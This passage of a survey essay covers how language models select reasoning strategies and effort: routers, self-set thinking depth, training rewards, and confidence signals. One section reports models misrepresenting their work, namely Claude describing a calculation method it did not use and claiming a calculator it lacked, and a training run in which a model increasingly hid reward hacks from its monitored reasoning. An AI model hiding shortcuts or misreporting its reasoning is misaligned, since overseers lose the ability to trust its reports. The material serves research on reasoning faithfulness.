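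Oh suggests that a later version of the system could read signals inside the model instead of asking it for a difficulty rating. Xiong and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens predict whether it is right better than its stated confidence does. A threshold on such a signal would resemble the way familiarity leads to retrieval in Schunn and colleagues' model. It would also take less computation than a written assessment, because the model already produces the signal.

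A model writing out its reasoning can develop only one written strategy at a time in a single response. But engineers can run several copies of the model at once, for example to produce Self-Verification's three candidate answers. The copies don't interfere with one another the way counting interferes with recall, although each one uses more computing. The case for a selector in a machine therefore depends on whether it saves computing or improves the answers, not on the limits of human memory.

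### Reading a strategy from written reasoning

Written reasoning gives researchers more to examine than a person's response time does. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 410,991 sentences from 15 models' solutions to 100 mathematical problems into eight types, such as planning, exploring, carrying out a method and checking. GPT-5 did most of the sorting, and its labels matched those of human judges for 86 percent of a sample of about 7,000 sentences.

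In models that write out long reasoning, planning was most common at the beginning and became gradually rarer, but continued after execution began. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, planning made up about 6 percent of the text and execution about 36 percent. When a model began exploring possible approaches, correct solutions more often went on to check progress or analyse the problem again, while incorrect ones more often continued with the calculation or stopped too early. This is only a correlation, and harder problems could cause both the difference in behaviour and the wrong answers. Still, the pattern suggests that models often revise their approach partway through, as children do when they switch strategies on a single sum. Monitor-Generate-Verify, by contrast, allows a new choice of strategy only after a complete attempt.

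However, a model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing showed the two parallel paths and no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. If Uittenhove and colleagues are right, adults make a similar error when they mistake fast counting for remembering.

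Written steps are sometimes accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the tracing confirmed that it took the square root of 64, as it had written. But for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing suggested that it was guessing.

The same uncertainty applies to the labels in Monitor-Generate-Verify. The third prompt includes an instruction to use the strategy the model picked, but the fourth prompt leaves that strategy out, so the system never checks whether the solution followed it. A model could pick "linear equations", solve the problem by ordinary arithmetic and still get a perfect score.

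Some newer models may also provide less written reasoning to check. Safety researchers say that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

Training can make written reasoning less informative too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for reward hacks, which earn a high score in training without properly doing the task, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

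Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. If those signs are a fair measure, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the written reasoning therefore seems to have made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

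Oh's experiment involved no training, so its strategy labels were under no such pressure. But Oh proposes that a future version could learn which strategies to pick by comparing high-scoring solutions with low-scoring ones. If the scores also depended on whether a solution appeared to follow its label, the model could learn to write solutions that match the label while reaching the answers another way. Engineers would then have to test the strategy by intervening inside the model, as the Anthropic researchers did with the year of the journal article.

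## Models and routers that decide how much to reason, 2021 to 2026

Monitor-Generate-Verify chooses among labels for mathematical methods. Most selectors in AI systems make a simpler choice, between answering quickly and reasoning at length. SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", has made this choice since 2021 using a fast solver, a slow solver and a third component that chooses between them. According to *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), that component bases its choice on the fast solver's confidence and the resources that thinking is expected to use. It is a fully separate selector, although it needs the fast solver's attempt before it can choose. Some later designs switch on simple signs of failure instead. In SwiftSage, for example, a small model acts until it makes no progress or tries something impossible, and then a larger planner takes over.

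In many current systems, the fast and slow solvers are one language model in two modes. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to set the mode. Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 have an on-off switch for thinking, gpt-oss has low, medium and high effort, and Seed-OSS accepts a maximum number of tokens. The user chooses the setting in all three cases, but engineers can automate the choice by placing it before the answer, inside the model's own response, or in a switch that operates while the model is writing.

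### One easy problem and one hard one

Adding 8 and 6 takes less reasoning than a competition problem that asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are the difference of two squares. The answer is 750: the 500 odd numbers, which are differences between neighbouring squares, and the 250 multiples of 4, such as 12 (16 − 4). A solver can easily miss the multiples of 4 and answer 500.

A router classifies the problem before the model answers it. For 8 + 6, it picks the quick mode, and the model writes "14". For the question about squares, it should pick the thinking mode. But that question is short and simply worded, so a router that relies on length and wording may pick the quick mode, and the model will then probably answer 500. The router can't correct the mistake because it doesn't receive the model's answer.

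A model that sets its own reasoning depth does not choose it in a separate step. Engineers either describe the policy in the prompt or train the model to follow it. For 8 + 6, the model answers without reasoning. For the question about squares, it starts reasoning, may find 4 = 2² − 0², and continues because 4 is even. The model therefore makes part of the choice while reasoning, much as people seem to decide to calculate only after they try and fail to remember the answer.

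With a switch, the model starts in the quick mode, and a monitor starts the long reasoning if it detects signs of doubt. The model gives "14" without any, so that answer stands. "500" stands too unless the model gives it with some hesitation, for the same reason that many people never question "10 cents".

### What HRBench found

Ning and colleagues compared these designs in May 2026 on six models, with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and 1,261 problems from five tests. Two tests were in mathematics (MATH-500 and the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition), one was in graduate-level science and two were in programming. Each model acted as its own router. With thinking off and at most 256 tokens, it rated the problem and picked full thinking, no thinking or, on some models, thinking within a budget.

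Their switch operated after the model had finished a quick answer, not during generation. If enough of the answer's tokens had been uncertain, the system started again with thinking on. This is closer to Siegler and Shrager's 1984 program, which counts after a failed search.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, including versions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the reward each one receives.

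| Design | AIME (%) | Science (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | Average of five tests (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | 53.3 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 52.4 | 5,500 |
| Always thinks | 70.0 | 54.5 | 21.6 | 50.9 | 16,400 |
| Sets its own depth | 80.0 | 63.1 | 29.9 | 57.6 | 12,400 |
| Router | 73.3 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 54.0 | 14,300 |
| Quick answer, then thinking if uncertain | 63.3 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 55.8 | 21,200 |
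| Sets its own depth, trained | 80.0 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 57.9 | 8,500 |
| Router, trained | 73.3 | 54.0 | 30.5 | 54.6 | 5,000 |
| Quick answer first, trained | 63.3 | 52.5 | 37.1 | 54.9 | 14,100 |

These averages are calculated from the published scores on the five tests. Ning and colleagues give averages that are all 10 points lower (47.6 percent for the model that sets its own depth, for instance), apparently by mistake. The differences between the designs are the same either way.

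Without training, letting the model set its own reasoning depth was more accurate than using a separate router on five of the six models, by 3.0 to 7.1 points, and 0.8 points less accurate on the smallest. On gpt-oss and Seed-OSS, thinking every time was more accurate than either method.

The trained router saved the most tokens. Training cut its token use by 65 percent with no loss of accuracy, compared with 31 percent for the model that set its own depth. Ning and colleagues trained only the router and left the answering model unchanged, so only selection changed, not execution. No experiment on people has separated the two so cleanly. Oddly, the trained router used even fewer tokens than never thinking, perhaps because it could pick a limited thinking budget.

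The averages also make the designs that select look better because each test counts equally, so the 30 AIME problems carry as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500. If every problem counts equally, the model that set its own depth solved about 734 of the 1,261, the untrained router about 711, and the model with thinking off about 735. The model with thinking off also used little more than a third as many tokens per problem as the one that set its own depth. On this mixture of problems, the best policy for Qwen3.5-9B may have been to leave thinking off.

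The name "never thinks" is misleading, because the model still wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per AIME problem with the thinking mode off. Turning the mode off removes a special block of reasoning, but the model can still work through the problem in its answer. Choosing between the modes is therefore not the same as choosing between retrieval and calculation.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage on science comes from selection. The model scored 63.1 percent on science when it set its own depth, about nine points more than with thinking always on or always off. Good selection could produce this gain if the two modes solve different questions. But the prompt also describes the model as an expert problem solver and includes an instruction to assess each problem first, which might improve the answers by itself. Ning and colleagues attribute the router's poor score on science to questions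 that the model can't answer in either mode, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the 63.1 percent score. It would help to run a choice/no-choice experiment that uses the same prompt throughout and imposes the depth in some conditions.

Trying a quick answer first worked best on programming. It worked poorly on AIME, where the uncertainty test triggered a second attempt on all 30 problems, so every quick attempt was wasted. The second attempt also often repeated the first one's error. Trying a quick answer first saves effort only when it succeeds often enough, as is also true for people who search memory before calculating.

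### Adjusting the length during the reasoning

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, built a control that does work during generation. They ran a model on 600 mathematics problems and recorded its internal state at the end of each step of reasoning, along with the number of tokens still to come, *r*. They converted this number into a difficulty between 0 and 1:

*d* = [ln(1 + *r*) − min] / (max − min)

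where min and max are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + *r*) in the sample. If the longest remaining stretch is 20,000 tokens and the shortest is 0, a step with 5,000 tokens to go has a difficulty of 0.86, and one with 100 to go has 0.47. A simple weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state predicted *d* closely, even for new problems.

While the model works on a new problem, DyCon computes this estimate after every step. When the estimate is low, DyCon makes words that introduce second thoughts less likely, so the model tends to finish sooner. For the problem about squares, the estimate should stay high until the model has dealt with the even numbers, and fall once it reaches 750.

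Tu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, the model kept its accuracy of 92.0 percent with 18.7 percent fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, it used 16.2 percent fewer tokens and scored 53.3 percent instead of 50.0, a difference of one problem.

Callaway and colleagues proposed that people searching memory repeatedly consider whether to continue, and DyCon applies much the same policy to reasoning. But DyCon measures difficulty by the length of the model's own reasoning, so a sum like 8 + 6 would look hard if the model reasoned about it at unnecessary length. The estimate predicts how much longer the model would continue, but a good stopping rule has to be based on how much longer the model should continue.

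### Does more thinking help?

A selector is useful only if thinking helps on some problems and not on others. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on questions about what the characters in a story believe. The hardest questions are about beliefs nested several levels deep, such as a belief about a belief about a belief. On one set of these questions, OpenAI's o3 answered 83.8 percent correctly at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 percent at its highest.

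The two modes of Qwen3-32B also solved partly different questions. At the deepest level, both modes solved 58 questions, only the thinking mode solved 49, and only the quick mode solved 39. The thinking mode therefore solved 107 in total and the quick mode 97, while a selector that always picked the right mode would have solved 146.

Thinking may have appeared harmful because some long responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where that limit falls in English text. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 percent instead of 48.1 when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. A similar limit could explain why thinking hurt performance on programming in HRBench, although the limit there was 32,768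 tokens.

### Rewarding thought for what it adds

RaM, short for rational metareasoning, trains a model with a version of Lieder and Griffiths' cost-benefit rule. The reward for a piece of reasoning is the increase in the chance of a correct answer minus a penalty for length. Suppose that 300 tokens of reasoning raise that chance from 20 to 90 percent, and that the penalty is 0.1 per 100 tokens. The reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For 8 + 6, where the chance was already 99 percent, the same reasoning would earn 0.01 − 0.3 = −0.29. The model learns to reason when the gain exceeds the penalty, without being told which problems are hard.

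Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, published in September 2026, use a measure of difficulty instead. They first have the original model attempt each training problem several times. For every later attempt, the reward is

*R* = *V*(1 + *λδ*) − *α*

where *V* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *δ* is the largest possible bonus for brevity, and *α* is 0.9 times the original model's success rate on the problem. If the model answers without thinking, *λ* is 1. If it thinks,

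*λ* = e^(−*αT*/*τ*)

where *T* is the number of tokens it writes and *τ* is the average number the original model wrote.

Suppose the original model always solves an easy problem, using 1,000 tokens on average. A correct answer without thinking earns the whole bonus, one with 1,000 tokens earns 41 percent of it, and one with 2,000 tokens earns 17 percent. Now suppose the original model solves a hard problem one time in ten, using 10,000 tokens on average. A correct answer with 10,000 tokens earns 91 percent of the bonus, and one with 20,000 earns 84 percent. Extra tokens therefore reduce the bonus much more on easy problems than on hard ones. Wrong answers earn no bonus, however short.

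The size of the bonus determines how much accuracy the model would give up to reduce effort. With *δ* at 0.2, answering the easy problem without thinking and being right 95 percent of the time gives an average reward of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 before subtracting *α*. Thinking for 1,000 tokens and always being right gives 1.08, so the model would learn to skip the thinking despite the extra errors.

Shim and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on about 40,000 competition problems. After training, it reasoned before answering on about 20 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and more than 70 percent of the hardest. On the easiest problems, its average response length fell from 1,199 tokens to 619, and it still answered 95.8 percent correctly.

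On AIME 2024, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46.0 to 56.0 percent, while the model used 27.9 percent fewer tokens. The model chose to think on every AIME problem, so choosing between modes can't explain this gain. DeepScaleR, which started from the same original model and trained on the same problems without learning to choose between modes, solved 58.0 percent with fewer tokens (8,473, against 10,236). Ordinary training on hard problems therefore explains the improvement at least as well.

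A closer test of selection compares When2Think with a version that never practised answering without thinking. That version scored slightly higher than the full one on both AIME 2024 (57.3 percent) and GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems (86.8 percent against 85.7). But it wrote 1,652 tokens per problem on GSM-Plus, compared with 1,052 for the full version. Learning to skip the thinking shortened the model's responses to easier problems without making it more accurate. Shim and colleagues call whether to think and how much to think "distinct but coupled" decisions.

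### Training the choice apart from the reasoning

When2Think applies its reward to the whole response. In *ADaPT*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this common practice damages the model's reasoning. Suppose a model solves the problem about squares correctly twice, once in 100 tokens and once in 3,000. A bonus for brevity makes the whole longer solution, including its correct steps, less likely relative to the shorter one. The bonus is meant to make the model start thinking less often, but it also reduces the quality of the thinking that remains.

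In ADaPT, every response begins with one of two markers, which opens either the fast mode or the slow one. The reward for efficiency applies only to the marker for slow thinking, and the rest of the response earns a reward only for being correct. If the fast mode is right on a share *F* of attempts at a problem and the slow mode on a share *S*, slow thinking earns an extra

−[*a*(*F* − *g*) + (1 − *a*)(*F* − *S*)]

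where *g* is the accuracy that fast answers should reach and *a* sets the balance between the two parts. With *a* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.75, a problem that both modes always solve gives slow thinking a penalty of 0.125. If the fast mode is right 25 percent of the time and the slow mode 75 percent, slow thinking earns a bonus of 0.5.

Li and colleagues also forced the trained model to use each mode in turn, which amounts to a choice/no-choice experiment. These are the averages over seven tests for a 7-billion-parameter model.

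| Condition | Correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode imposed | 57.9 | 423 |
| Slow mode imposed | 63.7 | 1,569 |
| Free choice | 62.7 | 1,031 |
| Same model trained only to be correct | 63.3 | 1,540 |

If the model had picked the slow mode at random on 53 percent of problems, it would have used the same 1,031 tokens and answered about 61.0 percent correctly, so choosing well added 1.7 points. On a test of everyday knowledge, letting the model choose was even more accurate than always using the slow mode (86.7 versus 83.5 percent), and it used a sixth of the tokens.

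The slow mode was about as accurate as the model trained only to be correct, so learning to choose did not damage its reasoning. This is the best evidence for treating selection separately during training. Three methods that reward the whole response scored somewhat lower than ADaPT, at 60.9 to 61.7 percent, but they also differ from it in other ways, so where the reward is placed may not be the only reason.

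The argument behind ADaPT also assumes that the length of a response depends only on its mode. This is too simple, since the slow mode averaged 327 tokens on one test and 3,772 on another. When2Think controls length within the slow mode, but ADaPT does not. ADaPT gives mode selection its own reward, but the same network still chooses the mode and solves the problem.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and train selection and execution one after the other. Their models choose among eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step, which resemble the strategies psychologists study more closely than thinking modes do. The training uses pairs of solutions and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. If a pair contains a poor strategy carried out well and a good strategy carried out badly, the model gets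 no clear signal about which to imitate.

They therefore had a model solve 450 problems once with each of eight strategies, and a second model scored every solution from 0 to 1. The first phase of training compared the best solution to each problem with the seven others. The second phase compared better and worse solutions that used the same strategy.

After the first phase, the models picked the best strategy on 68 to 78 percent of problems, up from 35 to 46 percent. Their accuracy improved much less. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from choosing the best strategy 44 percent of the time to 76 percent, but its accuracy on one test of 150 problems rose only from 64.2 to 66.1 percent, a gain of about three problems. The second phase raised that accuracy to 69.8 percent.

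Perhaps most of the strategies lead to the right answer when the model can solve the problem at all. The labels are also noisy. Mohsin and colleagues label a strategy best for a problem if it produced the best of eight single attempts, so an arithmetic slip can make a good strategy look bad. Their measure of selection therefore partly reflects luck in execution, which the two phases should keep separate from selection. Both phases helped, but showing that the separation itself helps would require a comparison with training on all the same pairs at once.

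### A strategy that this model can carry out

A strategy that suits a problem can still fail when a particular model tries to use it. Liang, Sun and colleagues studied this in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), using 4,895 competition problems, each with one human and one model solution. They extracted the strategies from both solutions, gave each one separately to two small models as a hint, and recorded whether the models solved the problem.

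How often a strategy appeared in correct solutions was a poor guide to whether it helped. In geometry, people tend to add lines to the figure and look for relations, while models tend to turn the figure into coordinates and equations. Hints about using coordinates or splitting a problem into cases often worked better when they came from a model's solution, and hints about similar triangles worked better when they came from a person's. A short human hint may leave out steps that a person would find obvious but a model can't supply.

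Liang and colleagues then built a selector that predicts how likely a given model is to succeed with a given strategy. They estimated this from repeated trials as

(1 + number correct) / (2 + number of trials)

so a strategy that worked in three trials out of four scores 4/6, or 0.67. The added numbers keep one lucky success from counting as certainty. A separate program learned to predict these scores for new problems and supplied the model with up to five strategies.

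With these hints, Qwen3-8B solved 74.0 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 67.3 percent without hints. Hints from human solutions alone gave 70.7 percent, and hints from model solutions alone gave 69.3 percent. Choosing hints from similar-looking problems gave only 68.0 percent.

This is evidence against a general-purpose selector that picks the best strategy for a problem without knowing which model will carry it out. The program that made the predictions was separate from the model and still improved its results, so a selector can be a separate component. But the predictions depend on what the model can do, so engineers who retrain or replace the model may have to rebuild the selector.

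### Running every strategy and choosing an answer

A system can also postpone the choice of strategy until it has several answers. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) had models solve logic puzzles with four strategies, such as making an assumption and looking for a contradiction. In TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 puzzles, the solver must work out who is lying from what the characters say about one another.

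Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 47.2 percent of these puzzles when it was free to use any strategy and between 45.1 and 49.0 percent when it had to use a particular one of four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can't select the best strategy by itself. They point out that for 82.9 percent of the puzzles, at least one of the four strategies gave the right answer, so a perfect selector would do much better.

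But four attempts at a puzzle will usually include more correct answers than one, even if the strategies make no difference. The models generated text partly at random, so their answers would vary from one run to the next. If every attempt had an independent 47 percent chance of success, at least one of four would be right 92 percent of the time. Running the same prompt four times would show how much of the gap is due to strategy. The nearly equal scores suggest that strategy may explain little of it. Phi-4 also applied the required strategies unevenly, using one in 99 percent of a sample but another in only 55 percent.

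Choosing among finished answers did help. The system took the most common answer and broke ties by the probability the model gave each response. Phi-4 scored 57.3 percent with this method, up from 49.0 percent with the best single strategy. On harder puzzles about who lives in which house, the score rose only from 27.3 to 28.2 percent.

The drawback is that the method writes four full solutions for every puzzle, even the easy ones. The trade-off between accuracy and computation was most extreme for one of the older methods that Ning and colleagues tested in HRBench. That method writes up to eight long solutions and favours answers that agree. It had the highest accuracy of all the methods on Qwen3.5-9B, 63.4 percent, but used about 83,000 tokens per problem, compared with 12,400 for the model that set its own reasoning depth.

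Choosing an approach beforehand can sometimes work nearly as well as picking the best of several attempts, with much less computation. In a programming test by Mohsin and colleagues, their trained model solved 79.2 percent of the problems in a single attempt, while the untrained model solved 79.8 percent with the best of eight attempts.

### What a selector needs to know

Whichever design they use, engineers need a signal that a quick answer is likely to be wrong. People have the feeling of knowing, and a language model's token probabilities can serve as a similar measure of confidence.

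A confidence measure can be accurate on average and still be useless for selection. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the success rate, but it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Selection requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a measure that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

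In October 2026 Bailo measured both properties in models that make quick decisions in the video game Doom, such as whether to fight, open a door or pick up an item. The test covered 600 decisions, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with a set of fixed rules.

| Model | Correct (%) | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 60 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Strands Decider | 59 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
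| Laya, base version | 56 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Clef-Flash | 54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The four models were about equally accurate, but they differed widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The best-calibrated model did not separate them best. The d′ of about 2 for people choosing between "retrieve" and "calculate" corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, and the students who chose how to round reached about 0.66. The tasks are too different to rank people against models on this measure, but the range is similar.

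Laya's score of 0.89 came from differences between kinds of situation. Its confidence was high in fights, which it handled well, and low when it should have headed for the exit, which it never did. Within one kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Its confidence depended on the kind of problem and had almost nothing to do with whether a particular answer was right. Familiar questions misled Reder's participants, and Claude, in a similar way.

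Such a signal can still be useful for selection. Bailo passed the 30 percent of decisions with the lowest confidence to a reasoning model, and compared this with passing on 30 percent at random. Selecting by confidence helped more for models with a higher AUROC, and in the best case it raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. Only about half the gain came from the reasoning itself. When the options appeared in random order, the gain fell to 8 points and Laya's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72. Part of the apparent link between Laya's confidence and its accuracy had therefore depended on where the right answer tended to appear in the list.

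Agreement between answers can be a better signal than confidence. When Zhang and colleagues picked the answer with the highest probability, Phi-4 solved 48.4 percent of the TruthQuest puzzles, slightly fewer than with the best single strategy. With a majority vote, it solved 54.9 percent. Using a model to check the reasoning gave mixed results. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 raised its own score from 63.4 to 74.1 percent by checking its answers, but when it checked Phi-4's answers, Phi-4's score fell to 46.9 percent. A vote needs several finished answers, so it can't be used to decide in advance whether a problem like 8 + 6 needs reasoning.

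A signal that triggers more reasoning is useful only if the reasoning helps. Bailo let the models play Doom live, with a reasoning model that took over when the fast one was unsure, stuck or repeating itself. The game continued while the reasoning model thought. In 33 games, no version of the system reached the exit. Following the reasoning model's plans made the player explore more of the map, but so did a fixed rule that ordered it to explore whenever the same signal occurred. The reasoning model had been told that some doors need keys, and it kept mistaking ordinary doors for locked ones.
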